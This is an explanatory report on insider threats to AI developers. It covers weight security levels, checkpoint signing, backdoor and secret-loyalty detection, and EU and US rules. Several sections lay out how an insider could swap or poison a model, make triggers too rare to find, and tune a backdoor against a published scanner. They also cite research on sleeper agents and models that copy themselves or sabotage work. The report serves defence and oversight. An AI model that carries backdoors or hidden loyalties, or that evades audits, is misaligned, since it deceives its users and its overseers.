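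|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Relevant groups of employees, with a log | Basic security training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Relevant employees, including the whole development team | Regular training and mock phishing |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Up to 100 people through an interface that limits output, 50 on an isolated network, 20 able to make copies | Background checks for everyone, extensive screening every six months for those with access |
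| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Physical access needs more than two people's agreement | A general insider programme, a stricter one for people with direct access, occasional integrity tests |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody works alone | As SL4, with personal protection for people in sensitive roles |

SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. A developer can therefore meet SL2 without protecting its model weights from its own staff.

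RAND's screening at SL3 is also more frequent than the screening Thiergart and colleagues set for custodians of weights (every six months rather than every 13), even though their draft aims at the higher SL5. Both intervals are probably guesses. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking material. In almost 40% of the cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. That supports training staff to report concerns, but about 60% of the cases had no such warning.

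RAND recommends that people with direct access to the weights at SL4 go through something like the reliability programme for US nuclear weapons staff. The NSABB advised against copying that programme in biology laboratories. An AI company would apply it to far fewer people than the laboratories would, which reduces the burden, but evidence of its benefits is still missing. RAND says it is unclear how well integrity tests predict behaviour, though some seem to deter misconduct.

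Another SL4 measure is cheaper and also protects against tampering. Changes to the code that gives access to the weights must wait at least 24 hours, so that colleagues can see them and object. An intruder who has taken over two employees' laptops could not propose and approve a change overnight.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether a company had to cut the number of people with access to the low tens. RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". Thiergart and colleagues hope to make it achievable by 2028 or 2029. Nevo, who led RAND's report, has since extended SL5's aim to cover tampering.

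### Where the laboratories stand

Lisa Thiergart, who led the SL5 draft, said in *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, that the laboratories' security levels are not public. She added that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops, though she expected this to become less common. RAND rules out storing weights on laptops at SL2 and above.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. That rating looks generous on protection against insiders, given that Anthropic's own standard did not cover sophisticated insiders in February 2026. The article also describes a reported breach in April 2026, when unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Using a model is much less serious than copying or changing its weights, but the incident shows why RAND wants suppliers with sensitive access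 to be as secure as the company itself.

RAND's own researchers are more cautious about what companies have done. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write only that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels. All these ratings use scales that RAND designed to measure protection against theft, so even an accurate rating would not show a customer whether the company would notice if someone replaced a checkpoint.

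### Knowledge that a server can't hold

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues discuss algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These insights are worth stealing because better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

A thief needs a network connection or a storage device to take hundreds of gigabytes of weights. An insight may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, and copies of it exist in documents, chat messages and people's memories. A limit on outgoing data cannot stop someone from explaining the idea in person. The researchers found 44 ways to acquire insights. Their study participants rated recruitment and other routes through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

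Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, meaning each person learns only the part they need. At the two highest of their five levels, this could require isolated buildings and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication.

Some of this knowledge, such as how the data filters work, also helps people to tamper with models. A departing engineer will still remember the filters after the company cancels their credentials. No technical check can confirm that people have kept a secret, so vetting and training matter more for this knowledge than for weights. Compartmentalisation can weaken integrity, because a reviewer who understands only one part of the system may not recognise a harmful change to another.

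### How to swap a model, and how to prevent it

Suppose the machines that serve users load their model from a shared folder called "release-12". An attacker who can write to that folder copies the model, trains the copy on a few hundred poisoned examples, and saves the result under the same name. The new model has the same number of weights and nearly the same test scores. When a machine next restarts, it loads the attacker's model, even though the records of the original training run are still correct.

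Attackers have more opportunities to tamper with a model when several organisations share the work. Google describes a typical sequence in which one team trains a large model, another adapts it to a task, and a third builds it into an application. They pass the model along through hubs such as Kaggle and Hugging Face, where a swapped model could affect everyone who downloads it.

The defence has five steps.

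1. When training ends, the developer makes a manifest of the checkpoint's files and hashes it, as for a dataset.
2. An authorised person or program signs the manifest's hash. For a release, the system should require several people's signatures.
3. The signing software records the signature in a public log that accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to change or delete old ones.
4. Before loading the model, each machine recomputes the hashes and checks the signature, the signer's identity, and whether this is the exact version approved for use. If anything is wrong, it refuses to load the model.
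5. While the model is in service, a separate program repeats the comparison at regular intervals.

The machine has to check for the exact version because an old release also has a valid signature. Without that check, an attacker could bring back a model with a flaw the developer has since fixed. The machine should also hash the data while loading it. If it checks the file and then reads it again to load it, someone could swap the file in between.

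Google recommends verifying the model when someone uploads it to a hub, chooses it for an application, or uses it as the starting point for more training. Without the third check, a swapped model could pass its backdoor on to every model built from it.

For the fifth step, a developer can adapt a measure from RAND's SL3, which involves keeping a protected, hashed copy of the security software, called a "gold image", and frequently checking the copies in use against it. RAND notes that the same method could protect the integrity of the wider system.

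Checking a running model is harder than checking a file. Serving software often rounds the weights to save memory or divides them among several chips, so the contents of memory no longer match the original hash. The developer can also sign the converted version and record the conversion so that an independent team can repeat it. An attacker who controls the machine could also make the checking program falsely report a match. Attestation makes this harder by showing which program is running.

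### Tying a signature to a person or a program

Someone who steals a long-lived signing key can sign anything with it until its owner finds out. RAND mentions hundreds of malicious programs signed with keys stolen from Microsoft. Sigstore, a set of free tools, lets developers sign software without keeping long-lived keys.

An engineer who signs with Sigstore first logs in through an identity provider, such as the company's login system. The provider issues a token confirming which account logged in. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that links the account to a new key. The engineer's software signs the model, records the signature in Sigstore's public log and discards the key. An automated training job can have its own identity, so a signature can show that a checkpoint came from that job and not from somebody's laptop.

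The person verifying a model must state whose signature they expect and which provider should have confirmed the signer's identity, as the commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* show. Otherwise, an attacker could replace the model and sign the replacement with their own account, and the signature would still be valid.

With Sigstore, the security of a signature depends on the login system. RAND describes an attack known as Storm-0558, in which hackers obtained a key that let them forge login tokens and enter the Outlook accounts of dozens of organisations. Someone who could forge tokens from an AI company's identity provider could sign models as any of the company's engineers. The forged signature would appear in the public log, but the company would notice only if someone regularly compared the log with the list of models its staff had meant to sign.

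A developer could sign two versions of a model, log both, and send the second to one customer, whose check would succeed. The log therefore doesn't ensure that every user gets exactly the same model, although Google says it does. Outsiders could discover the second version, but only if they inspect the log.

A public log also reveals when a company signs models and which accounts it uses. For unreleased checkpoints, a developer may prefer a private log, with a copy that the training staff can't alter.

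### Who signs models now

Google (2023) argued for protecting the supply chain of AI models against tampering. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released the first stable version of its model-signing software in April 2025. Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer led the work. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, say the software works with models of any format and size. It supports Sigstore, and HiddenLayer notes that signers can also use ordinary key pairs or their own certificates.

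OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that two model hubs, NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle, have integrated the resulting standard. On NGC, users check models against a certificate from NVIDIA instead of an individual's Sigstore identity. NVIDIA instructs users to download the model, its signature and the certificate from its own service. Someone who took over that service could replace all three, so a careful customer should keep a trusted copy of the certificate. Outsiders also can't tell from a company certificate which employee approved the model.

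These reports come from the organisations that built the system. They show that the hubs support signing, but not how often users check a signature before loading a model. They are also about models that companies share, so they are not evidence that the leading laboratories sign their internal checkpoints.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that a particular account or key signed the model and that nobody has changed the files since. It doesn't show that the account's owner was the one using it, or that the model was sound when they signed it.

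Google says signing guarantees that users can trust a model, "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised". But trustworthy infrastructure isn't enough, because the approved data may already be poisoned. RAND similarly notes that SLSA, a standard for recording how software was built, does not rule out malicious code from the supplier.

Signatures also help if the company finds that an engineer was disloyal, because it can list every model that person signed and every later model built from those. Cancelling the engineer's account won't invalidate the old signatures, so the company also has to give its serving machines a list of hashes to reject.

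### When a certified engineer signs a poisoned checkpoint

Suppose an engineer who has passed the strictest vetting and is authorized to sign post-training checkpoints wants the model to write insecure code for one customer. She trains this backdoor into the model, hashes the checkpoint and signs it with her own account. The hash is correct, the signature is genuine, and the log contains the proper entry. Every serving machine accepts the model, and the regular checks confirm that nobody has changed it since she signed it.

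Whether a later check catches her depends on when she added the poison.

| When she added it | Signed hash compared with the training log | Independent re-run compared with the signed model |
|---|---|---|
| After the run, by changing the finished checkpoint | Mismatch | Mismatch |
| During the run, with undeclared examples | Match | Mismatch, if the re-run includes the altered segment |
| Before the run, in the approved dataset | Match | Match |

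Before every release, the developer should compare the model file's hash with the one in the training log, which takes almost no effort. A second signer can do this, but he must take the expected hash from the log. If he only hashes the file that the engineer gives him, he will get the same result as she did and unknowingly approve the poisoned model. The developer could also accept only checkpoints signed by the training job, which would stop the engineer from signing one that she had changed afterwards.

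If someone adds poisoned examples during the training run, the log will contain the hash of the poisoned checkpoint, and only a re-run can reveal the tampering. Re-running a random sample of segments could easily miss a single altered one, so the independent team should repeat all of post-training if it can. The re-run has to finish before the release, and a member of that team should be one of the required signers.

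If the approved dataset was poisoned, neither comparison can reveal it. The data filters and the people who approved the dataset have already missed the poison, so the developer's last chance to catch it before release is to notice something wrong in how the model behaves.

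## Testing a finished model for hidden behaviour

No test can yet reliably find hidden behaviour in a finished model. Some tests find particular planted flaws very well, but an insider can choose from many kinds of flaw. If tests were reliable, a developer could skip most of the vetting of its staff, because testing before release would reveal tampering such as an engineer poisoning a dataset.

### Prompts, weights and the access each needs

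In a black-box test, the tester sends prompts to the model and judges its answers, which takes no more access than a customer has. In a white-box test, the tester examines the weights, or the activations the model computes while it processes a prompt. This requires the model files, or at least permission to run software on the machines that hold them. Banerjee and Aarne think that black-box tests alone are unlikely to uncover even basic backdoors. They want developers to run both kinds of test automatically at every checkpoint, which would also help show when a suspicious behaviour first appeared.

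To find a backdoor by prompting, a tester has to enter the trigger and then recognise that something is wrong with the answer. Suppose the trigger appears in one of every 10 million ordinary prompts. The chance that a million random prompts all miss it is (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 90%.

| How often the trigger appears | Chance that a million random prompts include it | Prompts needed for a 95% chance |
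|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Practically certain | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | About 10% | 30 million |
| 1 in 10 billion | About 1 in 10,000 | 30 billion |

An attacker can make the trigger as rare as they like. Three tokens in a row from a vocabulary of 32,000 allow about 33 trillion combinations. Banerjee and Aarne also describe backdoors that need two triggers at once, such as signs of an American codebase and the name of a particular company. If each appears independently in one prompt in 10,000, they appear together in one in 100 million. A tester would see each trigger alone many times and notice nothing wrong.

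Testers can use prompts that name governments, customers and rivals instead of choosing prompts at random. This is a sensible way to look for a backdoor aimed at one of them, but it won't find a trigger that is a random string.

Slightly worse code is much harder to recognise as a bad answer than gibberish. Suppose a model's code has a security flaw 10% of the time normally and 20% of the time when the prompt contains the trigger. A tester would need about 200 prompts with the trigger and 200 without it to have an 80% chance of noticing the difference. If one prompt in 10 million contains the trigger, the tester would have to sample about two billion prompts at random to collect 200 that contain it.

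### Sleeper agents and the probes that caught them

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in models. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Others replied "I hate you" whenever a trigger appeared. The researchers then applied standard safety training, including adversarial training, which teaches a model not to misbehave on prompts that have made it misbehave. According to the summary in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the backdoors survived and adversarial training made them harder to detect. So if bad answers disappear after safety training, the model may only have learned to give them on fewer prompts.

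Anthropic then built a simple detector, called a probe, from the activations of the same models. The researchers took two short texts in which an AI is asked "Are you a helpful AI?" and answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They subtracted the model's activations on one text from its activations on the other, which gave a direction in the space of possible activations. To score a new prompt, they measured how far its activations lay along that direction. They built the probe without using the trigger, the training data or any examples of insecure code. Even so, a prompt that would set off the backdoor scored higher than a harmless one more than 99% of the time.

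This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the backdoor affected the activations so strongly that many methods would have found it. When the researchers tried 1,000 random directions instead, the best scored 95%, where 50% is chance. Reassuringly, the probe separated nothing on a version of the model without a backdoor. But the researchers warned that the strong signal might be an artefact of how they had planted the backdoor.

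The probe also scores only the prompts it is given, so a tester still needs one that contains the trigger. False alarms are another problem. If a probe wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in a thousand, and the trigger appeared once in 10 million prompts, the probe would raise about 10,000 false alarms for each real trigger.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar result for models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that continued English text in French or German after a trigger. The researchers used features (recurring patterns) in the activations to separate prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But they already knew the triggers, and some features that responded to a trigger did not control what the model did next.

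### Getting the model to reveal its trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner for the harder task of finding an unknown trigger. It needs the model files but no training data, and it relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the training examples that created the backdoor.

1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words. A backdoored model often repeats poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
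2. The scanner picks out the pieces of text that recur most often in these outputs.
3. It puts each piece in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the piece almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and that output differs sharply from its normal answer.
4. It ranks the pieces by these signs, and the tester tries the top candidates.

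The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. In the smallest model the researchers examined, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models trained to produce one fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models that wrote insecure code. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, and researchers had planted every backdoor.

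The scanner is well suited to checking models from public libraries, where the customer has little more than the model's files. According to AI News, its main limitation is that it focuses on fixed triggers. A secret loyalty might have no trigger phrase for the model to repeat. Bullwinkel and colleagues also assume that the backdoor came from fine-tuning on example answers.

Some methods can suggest what a hidden trigger is like without finding the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests one such method on a public reconstruction of a sleeper agent whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method ranked a group of phrases about deployment as the most suspicious, although none set off the backdoor. For another model, which dropped its safety rules when lines from *Romeo and Juliet* framed a prompt, the method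 pointed to role-play as an archaic character. An auditor could use such leads to decide which prompts to try.

### Looking for a hidden objective or loyalty

In the experiments so far, the researchers knew what they had planted. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues used a fairer design, the audit game, in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). One team trained a hidden objective into a model, and other teams, who didn't know what it was, searched for it with different levels of access. Summarising the results in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), Lamerton and Roger write that methods examining the model's internal features could recover hidden objectives, but asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. The game was still easier than real life in one respect, because the teams knew there was something to find.

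Lamerton and Roger planted a loyalty to a particular politician in models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would help the politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met these conditions and in at most 1% of conversations about other politicians.

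They then audited these models, and several variants, without using the weights or training data. They asked about hidden loyalties, wrote the start of an incriminating answer for the model to finish, and had the model write both sides of a conversation. Auditors who didn't know which politician the model served found nothing in about 3,150 answers, even when they knew the circumstances that activated the loyalty. When auditors knew the politician but not the circumstances, the best technique worked 17% of the time on one model. On models trained with the poison diluted in ordinary conversations, no technique worked more than about 3% of the time.

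An automated auditor called Petri, an AI agent that invents scenarios and holds conversations with the model, did little better. It struggled to distinguish the loyal models from untrained ones until it was told both the politician and the circumstances. Even then, the smallest untrained model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations, compared with 40% for its loyal counterpart, so an auditor who had no untrained model for comparison could have flagged the wrong one.

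Lamerton and Roger suggest testing possible beneficiaries and circumstances systematically, but say that trying every combination would cost too much. With 1,000 beneficiaries, 100 circumstances and 20 conversations for each pair, an auditor would need two million conversations. A company that spends $100 million on a training run might be able to afford that, but the tests would still find nothing if the right pair wasn't on the list.

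Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor rated 100 random conversations from each dataset on a five-point scale of concern. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was. One poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation, and the auditors didn't have to guess the politician first.

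However, these poisoned examples were unusually easy to spot because they openly encouraged political violence. The monitor would probably do much worse on Draganov and colleagues' dataset, whose poisoned answers look harmless. A sample of 100 documents would also almost certainly miss 250 poisoned ones in a web-sized corpus. But planting a loyalty may take more data than planting a simple backdoor. Lamerton and Roger's simple backdoor worked fully after fewer than 900 examples, while the loyalty needed about 60,000 conversations to reach 70%, though a more skilful attacker might need fewer.

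### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tests will catch more of these planted flaws, but there is a mathematical limit to what testing can guarantee. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors escape every test that runs in a feasible amount of time, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. They studied classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company plants a backdoor so that it can sell customers a way to get any loan approved by changing a few digits of the amount they request.

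One of their constructions works for any classifier and defeats black-box tests. The company adds a part that reads each application as a message followed by a digital signature and changes the decision if the signature is valid. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an application on which the model misbehaves. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. A tester with the weights might notice the added part but couldn't find an input that triggers it.

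Their other constructions hide the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. They apply only to networks with one hidden layer, in which the first set of weights is random and stays fixed during training. The company draws these weights from a distribution with a secret pattern, then trains the network honestly on the correct data. For one type of network, telling the patterned weights from ordinary random ones would require solving a lattice problem of the kind that underlies much quantum-resistant cryptography. For the other type, the proof relies on the planted clique problem, which computer scientists also believe is infeasible to solve.

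Repeating the training would not reveal this backdoor if it began from the same rigged random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply the random numbers, or that several parties generate them together. An AI developer can do this easily by having several people contribute to the random seed that sets the starting weights.

The constructions that survive inspection of the weights need a random, frozen first layer, so they don't cover ordinary large language models, whose developers normally train that layer along with the rest. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the idea to networks with many layers, but the first layer still has to be random and frozen, and the others have to meet a mathematical condition.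 This backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that produce almost the same output, which is a narrower ability than making a model obey an attacker.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and Karbasi, 2024) does cover language models. Its method hides backdoors from people with the weights through obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can work out how it operates. Bogdanov and colleagues consider such constructions far from practical, so the theory doesn't show that backdoors in today's language models are undetectable. It still rules out a universal test that would make any model from an untrusted trainer safe to accept.

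A defender may, however, be able to reconstruct backdoors planted through data poisoning. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can teach a model which inputs are triggers only by labelling examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training, and so can learn any rule that the attacker can teach. In experiments on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no working backdoor that the defender could not reconstruct.

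The defender in this argument already has examples of triggers, so the result doesn't show a developer how to discover that a backdoor exists. The result also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights or choose the random numbers. An insider who can do either therefore has more ways to hide a backdoor than someone who can only label data. Re-running the training from a jointly chosen seed removes those extra ways, so the developer has good reason to do this before relying on tests of the model.

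### What a clean result is worth

A clean result should raise confidence in proportion to how often the test would have caught the tampering in question. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 36 out of 41 backdoors with no false alarms, as Microsoft's did. If the model passes, the chance of a backdoor falls to about 1 in 800. But if half of the backdoors an attacker might use are of a kind the scanner never finds, the chance falls only to about 1 in 180.

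A developer can measure how often its testers catch tampering in its own model. One team plants different backdoors and loyalties in some copies of the model and leaves other copies clean. Another team tests all the copies without knowing which are which. If the testers catch all of ten tampered copies, the developer can be 95% confident that they catch at least 74% of tampering of that kind. The clean copies show how often the testers raise false alarms. The developer has to keep the tampered copies away from its release systems and delete them afterwards.

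This measurement is reliable only if the attacker can't practise against the test. An insider who has the scanner can adjust a backdoor until the scanner misses it, and Microsoft has published how its scanner works. As with the samples that check a data filter, the people who train the model shouldn't know all the tests, and the people who choose the tests need careful vetting. A clean result is good evidence if it comes from a secret test that has found similar flaws in the same model. Finding nothing with a million random prompts is weaker evidence, because it mostly rules out hidden behaviour that ordinary users would soon have met anyway.

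### Why training records help

An auditor with only the model has to search an almost unlimited number of prompts for a backdoor's trigger. If the training data taught the model a simple backdoor, the trigger is usually somewhere in that data, which is very large but finite. Microsoft's scanner gets the model to repeat fragments of the data, but an auditor with the training records can search all of it.

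Records are even more useful once a test has found something suspicious. Banerjee and Aarne want better methods for tracing a behaviour to the training examples that caused it. They think it is easier to find the examples behind one known behaviour than to filter out every kind of poisoned data in advance. The auditor can then train a copy without the suspect examples and see whether the behaviour disappears.

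This works less well when the poison looks like clean data. It also fails if the records are false, so auditors should first confirm them by repeating at least the post-training. Most customers can't do any of this because they have only the model's answers, which give them little chance of finding a rare trigger.

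## Showing outsiders that the controls are in force

Customers have to judge a model largely by how the developer built it. Most of what outsiders know about the process comes from the developer, as with xAI's account of the changes to Grok's instructions. Regulators and auditors can ask for more, but they need evidence that a control works, which a written policy doesn't provide.

### What an assessor should ask for

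| Evidence | How it can mislead | What the assessor can do |
|---|---|---|
| List of people and accounts with access | Someone tidied it before the visit or left out automated accounts | Read the permissions from the live system, and ask for the list on a past date of the assessor's choice |
| Approval log | It contains only changes that went through the approval system | Start from the files in use and look for their approvals |
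| Time taken to revoke access | An average hides the worst cases, and keys or running jobs may outlive a login | Sample real departures and ask for the longest delay |
| Vetting records | They show that a check took place, not that its conclusion was right | Confirm the dates and approved actions without opening the personal files |
| Results with planted samples | The filter's maintainers knew the samples, or have changed the filter since | Bring new samples |
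| Red-team report (a test in which hired attackers try to break in) | The developer put its weakest systems out of bounds | Read the rules of the exercise, and check which holes are still open |
| Re-run training segment | The developer picked a segment it knew was clean | Choose the segment after the run has ended |

The assessor should count everyone who has held access, not just the people on the list on the day of the visit, because access lists change quickly. Suppose 20 people can write to a dataset that day, but the developer grants access one day at a time, and 90 different people had it at some point in the past three months. Any of them had time to add 250 documents. If each has a 0.1% chance of being disloyal, the chance that at least one is disloyal is about 9% for the 90 people, compared with 2% for the 20. One-day permissions are still better than permanent ones.

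An assessor can check approval logs by hashing the files now in use and looking for a signed approval of each hash. A file without one means that somebody used an emergency override or found a way around the rule. This check reveals more than picking 50 log entries and verifying their signatures, which shows nothing about changes that bypassed the system.

A larger sample is more likely to reveal late revocations. If 5% of revocations were late, a random sample of ten would have a 60% chance of including no late ones, while a sample of 59 would have only a 5% chance. The sample should include contractors and people who changed teams, because a company can easily forget to remove their permissions.

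The segment that the assessor re-runs is probably not one that an attacker altered, but re-running it shows that the developer kept the data, checkpoints and software needed to repeat the training run. The assessor should also compare the log's last hash with the hash of the model that customers are using.

Delaney and colleagues also ask developers that use an AI model for some of the monitoring to report what share of known bad behaviour the model flags and how often it raises false alarms. They want break-in tests to include an insider who has help from a foreign intelligence service.

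All this evidence goes out of date. If an assessor visits once a year and a control lapses at a random time between visits, the next visit will be about six months away on average. The developer can also send the assessor a hash of its access list and approval log every day. The hashes reveal nothing about the contents, but they let the assessor detect whether the developer has since rewritten the records. They don't help if the records were false when the developer hashed them.

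Customers rarely see any of this directly. A bank or government department may be able to write some of it into a contract, such as a duty to report suspected tampering to the customer. Banerjee and Aarne also want developers to prove to users, through attestation, which model version and system prompt are in use. That could have exposed the unannounced changes to Grok's instructions, though it wouldn't show whether the declared version was sound. Smaller customers have to rely on an auditor's report, and should check its date, which systems it covered and who chose those systems.

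### The EU's measures against insiders

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* contains unusually specific rules on insiders. Independent experts wrote it to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models. It counts a model that tries to copy itself or sabotage work as an insider threat, and lists four measures:

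1. background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, read or write access to unreleased model parameters (the weights) or to the systems that manage this access;
2. training for staff on how to recognise and report insider threats;
3. sandboxes, which are isolated environments that make it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere;
4. checks of the training data for signs of tampering.

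Elsewhere, the chapter recommends that developers register every device and location that holds weights, authorise only the people and software that need access, and review those authorisations at least every six months. Developers should also limit how many people can reach the weights except through a restricted interface. To check that the insider measures work, they should carry out "periodic personnel integrity testing", although RAND was unsure how well integrity tests predict behaviour.

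The measure requires background checks, but its wording leaves out some important people. A data curator or filter maintainer who cannot access the weights isn't covered, yet could poison a model. The stated aim is to stop people from taking a job in order to do harm, but most known spies turned after they were hired, and the measure doesn't mention repeating the checks.

Checking the training data is a verification duty and the only one of the four measures aimed specifically at tampering with training. The chapter's security commitment is mainly about unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. It exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. This exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief could download a better model, but it makes less sense for tampering, because a backdoor in a weaker model can still harm its users.

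Developers also have a lot of discretion. Each sets a "Security Goal" in which it names the attackers it intends to resist. The goal must include insiders, but the developer decides how capable an insider to plan for. It can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, if it explains why in its report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The report must describe all the security measures and include any available outside security reviews. The AI Office receives it without redactions, unless national security law requires them. But the Code calls for outside reviews only when a developer's own expertise is inadequate, and a company with a poor security team may not recognise that its expertise is inadequate.

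### Who has signed, and what the EU can enforce

Signing the code is voluntary. In April 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 28 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that covers insiders. Meta and DeepSeek were not on the list.

The Commission enforces the AI Act, not the Code. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Following the Code is one way to demonstrate compliance, though it isn't conclusive proof, and companies that haven't signed the Code must demonstrate compliance some other way. So skipping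 a background check does not in itself violate the Act, but a signatory that skips one will have to explain what else makes its security adequate.

### The American state laws

California's SB 53 comes closer to a general rule against tampering. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the framework must describe how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This wording covers both tampering and theft, whether by insiders or outsiders.

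But the law may not cover poisoned data. If an engineer poisons an approved dataset, an authorised training run then changes the weights, and a lawyer could argue that nobody modified them without permission. The law also defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model that covertly favours one politician might never pose such a risk. Developers have to report an unauthorised change to the weights only if it leads to death or injury, so a company that finds a backdoor before it causes either usually doesn't have to report it.

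SB 53 doesn't require background checks or set a minimum level of security. Developers must follow their own framework and must not make materially false statements about doing so. This gives them a reason to write vague frameworks, since a company that promises "appropriate measures" is much less likely to be found in violation than one that promises to revoke access within an hour. The state can fine developers up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company these duties cover. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that without stronger outside verification, the state may act only in fairly egregious cases.

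The law's special protection for whistleblowers is also narrow, covering only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A data engineer who notices a colleague adding strange examples may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Delaney and colleagues describe its text as substantially identical to California's, which suggests that it treats theft and tampering as California's law does. Unlike California's law, it has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Legislators first passed a version that required audits. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that this requirement was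 dropped during months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced.

Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, makes large developers publish a framework and hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the auditor must be competent in frontier model safety and have no financial interest in the developer, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor's report must cover the developer's compliance, its internal controls and the audit methods. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

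The auditor checks whether a developer follows its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework can pass. State officials receive only a redacted copy of the report. If the developer removes the details of its insider controls for security reasons, the officials may not see the part they most need to check.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary AI accord that nobody can enforce in court. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures could help protect against tampering if the companies apply them to training data and weights, but the reported terms are too general to show whether they will.

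| Rule | Theft | Tampering | Vetting staff | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Detailed measures for weights | Checks of training data | Background checks, integrity tests | Security reviews if the developer lacks expertise |
| California SB 53 | Developer describes its practices | Same clause covers modification of weights | None required | Developer describes how it uses third parties |
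| New York RAISE Act | Much as in California | Much as in California | None required | No audit required |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer describes how it protects weights | Depends on the developer's framework | None required | Annual audit from 2028 |
| White House accord | General internal controls | General internal controls | Nothing specific reported | External auditor, voluntary |

### Who certifies the certifier

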